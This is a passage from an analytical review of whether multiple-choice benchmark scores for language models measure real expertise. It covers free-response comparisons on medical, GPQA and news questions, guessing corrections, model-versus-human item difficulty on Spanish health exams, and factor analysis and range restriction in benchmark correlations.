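Nananukul and Kejriwal intended question reconstruction as a rough test for memorised questions. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with options (88.4% against 81.0%) and 14.5 points without them (62.9% against 48.4%). But some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, and the link between the two disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question.

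Further checks also suggest that the models were not recalling the questions from memory. Two model raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, the models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it. Telling them which benchmark a question came from did not bring their versions closer to the original text.

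The reconstructions mostly show how much the options reveal about the question, as earlier work on ARC found with school science. These clues probably explain little of the high multiple-choice scores, since models still correctly answered 81% of the questions they could not reconstruct.

### GPQA and the news

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran GPQA Diamond without its answer options in June 2026. Five models graded each written answer against the reference by majority vote, and no model graded its own answers. On the questions and 11 models common to both formats, mean accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%.

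The free-response results cover only the 79 questions for which all 18 models in that run gave a usable answer. The excluded questions were harder, so scores on the full set would probably have been lower.

Chen was mainly interested in questions that every model gets wrong, because no method of choosing among the models' answers can get those right. There were none among the 130 questions with options, but 10 among the 79 without them. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference. If 18 models all guessed blindly among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is only about 0.6%, so multiple choice can hide the fact that no model knows the answer.

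*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used questions that leave less room for interpretation. It asked six chatbots with web search about details in that day's BBC reports, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks. On 850 pairs of answers from one day in April 2026, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers.

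The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same without the options, although GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. Options may help differently when a model can search, because they give it terms to search for and candidate answers to confirm. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what models know without looking things up.

### What the guessing correction predicts

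Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing lucky guesses. If the options contributed only lucky guesses, the multiple-choice score corrected for guessing should roughly equal the free-response score.

The last column of the table below puts the comparison another way. If m is accuracy with options and f is accuracy without them, and if a model never loses a question by seeing the options, then its success rate on the questions it could not answer unaided is

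g = (m − f) / (1 − f)

Blind guessing would make g 25% with four options and 20% with five.

| Questions and models | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, mean of 12 models | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | 64% |
| Medical, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 86.4% | 65.9% | 70% |
| GPQA, mean of 11 models | 66% | 54.7% | 51% | 31% |
| GPQA, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% | 61% |
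| News, all six chatbots | 86.9% | 83.6% | about 71% | about 55% |

The correction overestimates free-response accuracy by more than 25 points on the medical questions, but it is off by less than four points for the average model on GPQA. One possible explanation is that a model that can't answer a GPQA question also can't rule out the distractors, so it does little better than chance, much as the skilled outsiders did when GPQA was tested on people. The medical distractors would then be easier to reject, or the right answer easier to recognise among them.

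The medical results also suggest that the models' own mistakes were often missing from the distractors. A model whose mistaken answer is not among the options can rule that answer out and try again. About 25% of the written answers marked right repeated the key word for word (3,892 answers), but only 3% of those marked wrong repeated a distractor (482 answers). If the distractors had usually included the models' own mistakes, the second percentage should have been much closer to the first. The comparison is crude, because a key may be phrased more naturally than a distractor, and some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable replies to a vague question.

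None of this proves that GPQA has better distractors. The two experiments used different models and graders, and the close match for the average GPQA model could be a coincidence, with opposing errors canceling out. Tempting distractors might lead a model to miss some questions it could answer without options, while recognizing the right answer in the list helps it get others. As the MATH results showed, similar averages can hide large disagreements about individual questions.

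The best model on GPQA also fits the reading poorly. It did much better than blind guessing on the questions it missed without options, perhaps because a strong model knows enough to rule some options out. This result rests on only about 18 missed questions, and the best model may have been different in each format. But the earlier results from Chandak and colleagues suggest the same. If their drop of more than 20% means percentage points, their best model scored over 80% with options. The correction for guessing then predicts a score of at least 73% without options, but they observed 60%.

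### Questions that need their options

A model may also lose points because some questions don't work without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for the true statement about a particular baby tooth. Without the options, many statements would be true, and the model can't know which one the examiner had in mind. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report removing such items, and neither does Chen.

Suppose that a share u of the medical questions can't be answered without options, and that every model gets them wrong. Accuracy on the remaining questions is then 50.9% divided by 1 − u, which reaches the 76.4% that the correction predicts when u is 33%. A share that large is plausible, since Chandak and colleagues' graders dropped 36% of GPQA Diamond for being too vague or having more than one answer.

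However, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76.5% of the MedQA questions correctly without options, so at most 23.5% of them can be impossible, and u would have to be 29% to close the average gap on MedQA. Across all three sets, u = 24% would close the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna but leave the average model nine points short. Bad questions could therefore account for much of the medical gap, but probably not all of it. The limit is less strict for questions that are vague but not impossible, because a stronger model may be better at guessing what the examiner wanted.

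The most direct test is to remove questions with vague stems before taking away the options, as Chandak and colleagues did. Scores on their filtered GPQA questions still fell by more than 20%, so vague stems can't be the only cause of the drop. Nobody has yet published the same check for the medical questions. Until someone does, the 50.9% is best read as a low estimate of what these models can answer without options.

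### Strict graders

A grader that rejects good answers would also make the fall look larger than it is. To check for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian with training in physiology and pathology to review 50 of the grader's decisions. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and called the remaining one borderline.

Although all 25 rejections checked were correct, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 11% (the upper end of a 95% range). About 49% of all answers were rejected, so wrongful rejections could account for five or six points of the fall, far less than the 25-point gap. But the veterinarian saw the judge's decision and reasons before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The judge also compared answers with the key, so it would reject a different treatment that is as good as the keyed one, and a reviewer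 working from the same key might not object.

The strictness of the grading mattered more for GPQA than for the news questions. Chen counted 10 GPQA questions that every model missed when a majority of the judges had to accept an answer. The count rose to 19 when all the judges had to accept it and fell to three when only one did. Names, dates and places are easier to match than explanations, and all three graders of the news questions agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so the choice of grader hardly affected the result.

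### Answers that are right only without the options

Options can also hurt a model's performance. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings lasting from ten minutes to more than two hours, asking each of 1,080 questions with and without four options. Model judges graded the written answers from 0 to 1 against a list of required points. For the five commercial models, the researchers counted scores of 0.8 or more as passes and 0.2 or less as fails, and set aside the 39% of answers in between.

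| | Written answer passed | Written answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the key | 21% | 19% |
| Chose a distractor | 6% | 15% |

Cases where a model answered correctly only with the options were about three times as common as cases where it answered correctly only without them. For example, all five models chose the correct start time of a customer's testimonial, 08:12, from the list, but none gave it without the options. Two quoted the testimonial's opening sentence and still gave the wrong time.

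The 6% in the opposite cell is not negligible, because when a model's written answer clearly passed, the model still chose a distractor 22% of the time (6 out of 27). On one question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

Some of these reversals may be chance, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Huang and colleagues also kept a question only if a language model got it wrong when given the options and a transcript but no audio. This favours questions with tempting wrong answers, which could also have added to the reversals. Understanding long recordings is also a different skill from specialist knowledge.

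Still, the MATH results imply a similar rate. Multiple-choice marking was wrong on about a third of those problems, and in 15% of these errors the model could solve the problem without the options but got it wrong with them. That is about 5% of all the problems. The correction for guessing does not account for such cases, because it assumes that a model that knows the answer always chooses it.

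## Does a score mean the same for a model as for a human candidate?

Written exams leave out much of what doctors and lawyers do. They can't test whether a candidate notices that a patient is hiding something, or finds out what a client really wants. Licensing bodies can rely on these exams partly because they know other things about the candidates. American doctors must earn a medical degree and pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and supervisors watch trainee doctors at work and rate them.

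Abilities also tend to develop together in people. Medical students learn facts, practise reasoning and examine patients over the same years, so those who know more can usually do more. Suppose that exam knowledge and bedside skill correlate at 0.5 among doctors. Doctors who score one standard deviation above the mean on the exam will then average half a standard deviation above the mean in bedside skill, even though no question tested it. But we can't assume the same correlation for language models, which get their medical knowledge mostly from text.

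### What exams predict about doctors and lawyers

Even among people, the measured link between exam scores and results at work is modest. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) studied 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals who had one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, each standard deviation increase in a doctor's USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is a difference of about 0.16 percentage points, or one death in 640 patients.

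The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post on an earlier analysis of the same hospital data, calls the effect small for this reason. It also objects that the earlier analysis left out self-described hospitalists, who specialize in hospital care. But no measure of doctors could have predicted these deaths well. Abulela and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals.

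Another large study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists and 455,120 hospital stays. Within seven days, patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference in deaths was roughly 0.3 percentage points. Exam scores did not predict readmission within 30 days.

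Supervisors' ratings at the end of training, including those of medical knowledge, predicted none of these outcomes. However, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication did predict how patients rated the same doctors in their first year of independent practice. Exams and supervisors' ratings seem to measure different parts of the job.

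Organisations that run or help run the exams were involved in both mortality studies. Abulela and colleagues worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the certification exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024).

The evidence for lawyers is weaker. Jason Scott and colleagues compared bar exam results in Nevada with ratings of new lawyers by supervisors, peers and judges. Nevada Lawyer (2023), a magazine for the state's lawyers, reports that multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with rated effectiveness. Scores on the written parts were no more closely related to it overall, though they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings. In May 2025 Nevada's Supreme Court approved a new licensing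 exam that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

All these studies leave out people who never got a licence, which hides part of the relationship. If ρ is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the spread of scores among those who passed as a share of the spread among everyone, the correlation among those who passed is

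r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ at 0.5 and u at 0.6, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.33. The correction makes little difference for the bar exam, though. If "negligible" means an observed correlation of 0.05, the same formula implies only 0.08 among all candidates. Noisy ratings could hide more of the correlation, since supervisors and peers may be poor judges of a new lawyer, as supervisors apparently were of which doctors' patients would survive.

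### Items that work alike in both groups

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test written in difficult English lacks this property because some items also test English. A child who is still learning the language may do the arithmetic as well as a classmate and still score lower.

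A simplified version of the item curve that Land and Bikel used to find wrong keys makes the condition precise:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

As before, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Measurement invariance requires each item to have the same b for models and people, but it allows one group to have a much higher θ than the other. If models differed from people only in having a higher θ, they would be more likely to answer each item correctly, and the hardest items for people would still be the hardest for models.

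If a model and a person find different questions hard, they can get the same total score with different abilities. For example, on a hypothetical exam with 60 questions about facts and 40 about interpreting a case, a person who gets 48 fact questions and 32 case questions right scores 80%. A model that gets all 60 fact questions and 20 case questions right also scores 80%. An examiner who has seen many people score 80% would expect the model to get about 32 case questions right, 12 more than it did.

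### Four Spanish health exams

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) compared item difficulty for models and people on the January 2026 exams that rank Spanish graduates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The four exams had 839 valid items, each with four options. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt, for a total of 12 configurations.

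The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of the items correctly. On the 828 items with complete data, the configurations averaged 93.2%, while the candidates who answered averaged 62.5%. All 12 configurations were right on 668 of these items.

An exam that distinguishes well between people may barely distinguish between models. *The MIR 2018 Exam*, which analyzed an earlier medical exam in the same series, found a reliability of 0.944 among 3,868 doctors, so a similar exam would have ranked them in nearly the same order. In 2026, the six GPT-5.2 configurations all scored between 93.8% and 94.8%, a gap of eight questions.

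García-Hidalgo and colleagues then ranked the items by facility, the share of test-takers who got each one right, once for candidates and once for the model configurations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Within individual exams, the correlation ranged from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology.

Some of the gap between 0.40 and 1 is unavoidable, because the 668 items that every configuration answered correctly are tied for easiest. The researchers therefore simulated results in which models and people shared one scale of difficulty and models were better by the same amount on every item. With ties included, the expected correlation was 0.63, and none of 2,000 simulated results was as low as the observed 0.40. The researchers also expected about 51 items that every configuration got right but fewer than half the candidates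 did, and they found 147.

This is fair evidence that some items are harder or easier for models than their difficulty for people would suggest, but the simulation may make it look stronger than it is. The 12 configurations come from only four models, and versions of the same model tend to give the same answers. If each test-taker has an 85% chance of answering an item correctly, twelve independent test-takers would all be right 14% of the time (0.85¹²), and three would all be right 61% of the time. A simulation that treats the configurations as independent will therefore produce too few items with perfect scores and too high a correlation.

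Some items also differed because the researchers did not give the models the images that went with certain questions on the nursing and pharmacy exams. Accuracy on those questions was 71.2%, compared with 95.1% on the rest of the two exams. The gap was smaller on the medical exam, where the models did have the images: 89.9% on image questions and 96.6% on the rest.

Surface cues do not seem to explain the models' high scores. A classifier that used features such as option length and position chose the correct answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Always choosing the longest option did just as well, at 34.6%. But models were only about 1.6 percentage points more accurate on the items the classifier got right than on the others, and human candidates also found those items easier. After adjustment for how easy the items were for candidates, the models showed no clear advantage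 on the ones the classifier got right. The check covers a short list of cues, so it can't rule out subtler ones.

The study ran each configuration only once. This is probably a minor weakness, since *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* found that five older models repeated the same answer more than 98% of the time over five runs. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had only totals for each option, not individual candidates' answer sheets. They therefore could not formally test measurement invariance, which requires comparing people and models of equal ability item by item. They also did not check whether the models' training data included similar questions, which could make particular items unusually easy for them.

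### Whether models make the same mistakes

Exam writers often base wrong options on common misconceptions, so a candidate's wrong answer can suggest which misconception the candidate holds. If models chose the same wrong answers as people, an examiner could interpret the models' errors in much the same way.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared the wrong answers of language models and students on 3,202 four-option questions in six school subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of students were right. The models were open ones from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the smallest Qwen model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the largest Qwen model. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers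 would give 33%.

Those percentages come from models that saw all the options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how likely each model was to write the text of each option without seeing the others, the match fell to between 38.7% and 43.7% for all the models. Much of the resemblance to students therefore appears only when a model can compare the options, as students do.

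Whether 59.3% shows a moderate resemblance to students depends on how often students who answer incorrectly choose the most common wrong answer. In an example Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30% of students choose one distractor, 20% another and 15% the last. Of the students who get that question wrong, 46% (30 out of 65) pick the most common wrong answer. A model that picked it 59% of the time would be choosing it more often than those students do. The rise from 51.6% to 59.3% is also hard to interpret, because the largest model made only 435 mistakes, compared with 1,781 for the smallest, and the questions it still got wrong may have had one especially tempting distractor.

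García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated the missing baseline for the Spanish exams. Their 12 model configurations made 672 errors, and 63.7% of these were the candidates' most common wrong answer. The figure would have been 64.9% if the models had chosen wrong answers in the same proportions as the candidates who got those items wrong. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the true margin is probably wider than the calculated one because related configurations make many of the same mistakes.

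When these models are wrong, they are about as likely as a mistaken candidate to choose the most popular distractor. They differ from people more clearly in which items they get wrong. Choosing the same distractor does not prove that models and people share a misconception. The distractor may attract both groups because it resembles the right answer, or the model may have learned a common error from human writing. García-Hidalgo and colleagues chose the mistaken-candidate baseline after collecting the data, and they claim neither shared misconceptions nor a real difference.

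### Changes that should not affect the answer

Examiners also assume that candidates apply knowledge instead of reciting it, give the same answer when a question changes form but keeps its meaning, and notice when none of the options is right. Experiments published in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025 tested these three assumptions by giving eight models altered prompts from five medical benchmarks.

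They concluded that none of the three assumptions holds for models in general. Large models did better than small ones, and small models tended to give memorised answers even when they had the relevant knowledge. Every model often failed when no correct answer was available.

These are good reasons to question the assumptions, but human candidates also memorise past papers and misread reworded questions. As with the altered MedQA items, we would need human scores on the same questions to show that the problem is specific to models.

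The order of the options shouldn't matter either. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) summarises research from 2023 and 2024 in which models favoured certain positions, such as option A, and reordering the options changed the models' rankings. People also favour certain positions, which is one reason exam writers vary the position of the correct answer.

A tester can check whether a model favors certain answer positions by presenting each four-option item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always answered "A" would average 25% over the four versions but get no credit. A blind guesser would get credit on 0.4% of items (0.25⁴). *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, takes a similar approach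 and shuffles the options ten times.

The older findings probably overstate the problem for today's leading models on ordinary exams. GPT-5.2 at high effort answered 202 of the 203 Spanish medical items correctly. If the correct answers were spread over all four positions, a preference for one position can have caused at most one error. Option order could still matter on harder tests, where a model is often unsure and a small preference can decide its answer.

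It can be hard to tell which answer a model chose, a problem that hardly arises with a human answer sheet. Molfese and colleagues tested eight open models with up to eight billion parameters. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, a script that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" found no answer in about 8% of replies to a corrected set of MMLU questions. Such a script can mark a model wrong when a human reader would have seen the right answer. Better extraction programs and stricter answer formats reduce the problem, but requiring a fixed format can also reduce the reasoning that makes the models more accurate.

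### Different errors and expertise

None of this shows that the models lack expertise. Two good doctors can miss different questions, and a pharmacist and a surgeon certainly will. If a model knows rare drug interactions that most graduates have forgotten, its pattern of correct answers should differ from theirs.

The Spanish data give this reply some support. On 147 items, the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. On average, 24.4% of the candidates who answered these items got them right, while the models averaged 79.5%. Whenever at least 80% of candidates got an item right, at least half of the configurations did too, although García-Hidalgo and colleagues' simulation also predicted this from the models' higher overall accuracy.

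The 79.5% is also about what one would expect from a candidate who is better at everything. In the formula for P, raising average accuracy from 62.5% to 93.2% takes an increase in θ of roughly two to three units, which would also raise an item's facility from 24.4% to between 70% and 87%. However, every configuration was right on 77 of the 147 items, while the models averaged only 57% on the other 70. The models are strong on questions that mislead most candidates, but their accuracy varies between those questions in a way that the candidates' results don't predict.

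The reply therefore answers the claim that unusual errors prove ignorance, but it does not justify applying the human evidence to models. A hospital that hires a doctor with a high exam score can reasonably assume the doctor can take a patient's history, because medical school taught and tested that skill. A model could answer every question on the same exam correctly without anyone having checked whether it can take a history.

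## Do models that score higher on multiple choice also do better on other tasks?

People choosing between models often need only a ranking, and a test can rank models correctly even if every score on it is too high. If removing the answer options lowered every model's score by exactly 30 points, the best model would still come first. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. A cheap multiple-choice test might therefore rank models nearly as well as an expensive trial of real work.

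### Multiple-choice versions of written tests

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, tested this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models normally answer in writing. They collected wrong answers from 60 open models and used them as distractors in a four-option version. Models' scores on the written and multiple-choice versions had a correlation of 0.859, compared with 0.705 when the distractors were random numbers near the right answer. Distractors made from real mistakes therefore seem to make a test both harder and better at ranking models.

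One model with 32 billion parameters took seven hours to write its solutions and 13 minutes to answer the multiple-choice version, where it only had to produce a letter. The two versions disagreed partly because the script that graded the written test could not find an answer in many replies.

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, extended the comparison to general knowledge, reading and programming. They tested eight open models with up to about seven billion parameters at several points during training. The faster formats tested cut evaluation time more than 35-fold on average. The models ranked similarly on the multiple-choice and written versions, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 1.00. These correlations are imprecise. The reported significance values are consistent with a ranking of only five models, in which swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation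 from 1.00 to 0.90.

They also tried replacing a written test with an existing multiple-choice test of a similar skill. MMLU ranked the models in nearly the same order as TriviaQA, a trivia test with written answers (correlation 0.90). BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, did not rank them in the same order as SQuAD, where the model writes an answer drawn from a passage. The correlation was −0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Yet each model's scores on BoolQ and SQuAD mostly rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.79, so two tests can both track a model's progress and still rank several models differently.

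### A common dimension

Scores also rise together on tests that have little in common. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's τ of 0.80 between IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Ignoring ties, this means that nine out of ten pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests.

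Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. In its simplest form, with one hidden ability g, a model's score on benchmark i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the benchmark depends on g, and eᵢ is everything else, including measurement error and skills that only this benchmark requires. If we measure x and g in standard deviations, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

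One underlying factor accounts for most of the differences in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark's loading above 0.76. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the public Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all 12 of the benchmarks he chose. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a standard rule for deciding how many factors to keep again gave one. The true correlations may be stronger, because Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, concluded from more than 4,000 models that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related.

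In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension captures about half the variance in a large collection of benchmark scores, and GPQA Diamond has the largest weight on it. This makes GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test written by experts, a good choice for predicting a model's other scores from just one.

### Size and release date

Scores on different benchmarks could be correlated because newer and larger models improve at nearly everything, just as primary school pupils with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will show high correlations for this reason. One of its datasets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and those two models would rank the same way on almost any test.

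Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor (R² = 0.505). When he removed each benchmark's straight-line trend with release date and repeated the analysis with three factors, the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Researchers can study the effect of size in open models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, covers 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, which range from parsing logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicted. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but among models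 of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

Kearns went on to build what he calls a structured capabilities model. It has two steps:

capabilities = w · log(number of parameters) + a remainder for each model

score = loadings · capabilities + error for each task

The statistical model separates a language model's size from its capabilities, while still allowing size to raise them. It puts a task's quirks, such as confusing instructions, into the error term. It also lets scores follow an S-shaped curve, so that they level off near the floor and ceiling. An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and seemed to reflect size. In the new statistical model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

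A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably caused most of the change that Kearns attributes to removing a stand-in for size. How dominant the general factor looks seems to depend partly on the shape of the relationship the analyst assumes.

Kearns also held out one task at a time and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method that ignores measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Scores on other tasks clearly predict how a model will do on a new one better than size does, but it is uncertain whether separating out measurement error helps.

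A general dimension could exist for two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the contingent case, abilities are separate, but companies improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for expertise because in the contingent case, a high chemistry score predicts good chemistry work only while companies train for both.

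Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent case in a second, weaker dimension of benchmark scores. Models at one end are relatively good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are Claude models, and Anthropic has concentrated on coding and computer use. A better test would be a task that nobody trains for. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) comes close by asking models to predict their own behaviour, and its scores correlated at 0.59 with general ability. That is lower than usual, but the benchmark's experiments barely correlated with one another, so they may just be noisy.

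### Chemistry scores and chemistry work

A high correlation between models' scores on a chemistry exam and their performance on chemistry work would not show that the exam measures chemistry, because both could depend on general ability. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its general index and individual benchmarks. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of work-like tasks from their average on the other benchmarks, and explained 77% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. If a chemistry exam and a chemistry job depended on general ability this strongly and had nothing else in common, their correlation would still be 0.90 × 0.88, or about 0.79. To show that the exam measures something about chemistry, a researcher would have to find a higher correlation, or show that the exam predicts performance on the job better than a law exam does.

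The nearest evidence on subjects comes from Humanity's Last Exam. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 of its text-only multiple-choice questions. They checked whether questions from the same subject produced similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns, compared with an average of 3.1% for simulated models with only one ability. By this measure, two biology questions have no more in common than a biology question and an engineering question.

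Models' rankings, however, varied more between subjects than a single ability would predict. The median correlation between rankings in two subjects was 0.43. In simulations where models differed only in one general ability and answered the same number of questions, it was about 0.68, and fewer than 1% of simulations produced one as low as the real figure. Models seem to have somewhat different strengths, but this test measures them poorly. Chemistry, for example, had only 22 usable questions. At the average accuracy of 17%, a score on 22 questions has a standard error of eight percentage points, and blind guessing among six options would also score about 17%.

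General ability also doesn't fully account for the difference between performance on exams and at work. When Zhu extracted three factors instead of one, GPQA Diamond loaded 0.95 on an academic factor and 0.01 on a factor for work-like tasks. GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, loaded 0.13 and 0.84. However, the factors overlap heavily, so GPQA scores can still be related to performance at work, and the rule Zhu had chosen in advance did not support more than one factor.

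In Zhu's prediction test, release date and size explained 46% of the variance in the work benchmarks, the average of the other scores explained 77%, and the three factors explained 81%. Knowing what kind of test a model is good at therefore adds a little to knowing how good it is overall. This gain disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. The scores used to predict each work benchmark also included the other three work benchmarks, so the 77% overstates how much exam scores alone could explain.

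Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, came closest to comparing how well field-specific and general tests predict performance on other tasks. They wrote a test for each of 43 occupations in GDPval, using requests a worker in that occupation might make, and had a language model judge the replies. In most comparisons, these tests predicted GDPval scores for the same occupation at least as well as general benchmarks did.

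This modestly supports testing a model in the field where someone will use it. But the comparison covered only ten models, and the occupational tests required written work, as GDPval does, so they may have predicted better because of their format and not their subject. A better check would compare how well a nursing test and an accounting test in the same format predict nursing work. The difference may be small, since one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was best at 35 of the 37 work activities for which Wan and colleagues found a clear winner.

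Even a score for a whole field can be too broad. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) divides finance into competencies and compares how models rank on each with how they rank on average. In corporate finance, the mean correlation was 0.84 for commercial models and 0.70 for open ones. In personal finance, it was 0.80 and 0.64. Chance must explain part of the gap between these correlations and 1, but a company that wants help with one kind of financial task would be wise to test models on that task.

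### Comparing models with similar scores

Buyers usually choose among a few recent models with similar scores, not between a model from 2019 and one from 2026. A correlation calculated over many years of models will therefore mislead them about how well those scores predict performance on other tasks.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It also hid part of the relationship between exam scores and work among licensed doctors and lawyers, and the same formula applies. Here r is the test's correlation with some task across all models, and u is the spread of scores among the models being compared, as a share of the full spread. A narrower spread shrinks the part of performance that the score predicts, while the rest varies as much as before. The correlation among the remaining models is

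r′ = ur / √(u²r² + 1 − r²)

The table starts from a correlation of 0.90. Its last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also better at the task, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Spread of scores compared with all models (u) | Correlation (r′) | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 68% |
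| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

GPQA is near the bottom of this table. The leading models now score between 90% and 96%, a range about a tenth as large as the total rise in scores since 2023, so u is roughly 0.1. Even if GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.90 with performance on some scientific task over that whole period, the higher scorer of two leading models today would do better on the task only slightly more than half the time.

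The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every score. Near a test's ceiling, scores bunch together while performance on harder tasks can keep improving, so its result is only a rough guide. A harder test of the same kind would spread the scores out again and could recover much of the lost correlation.

Items also tell us less about a model that nearly always gets them right. In the item curves used earlier to find wrong keys, leaving aside lucky guesses, the information that an item gives about ability is

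a²P(1 − P)

P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is the item's sharpness. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when that chance is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so the item is less than a fifth as informative at 95%. A test can lose precision among the strongest models without being saturated. Sharma and colleagues found that the part of Humanity's Last Exam they used measured middling models most precisely and lost much of its precision among the two or three strongest. With only 29 models, though, the ability level at which the test was most precise shifted from one run of the fitting procedure to the next.

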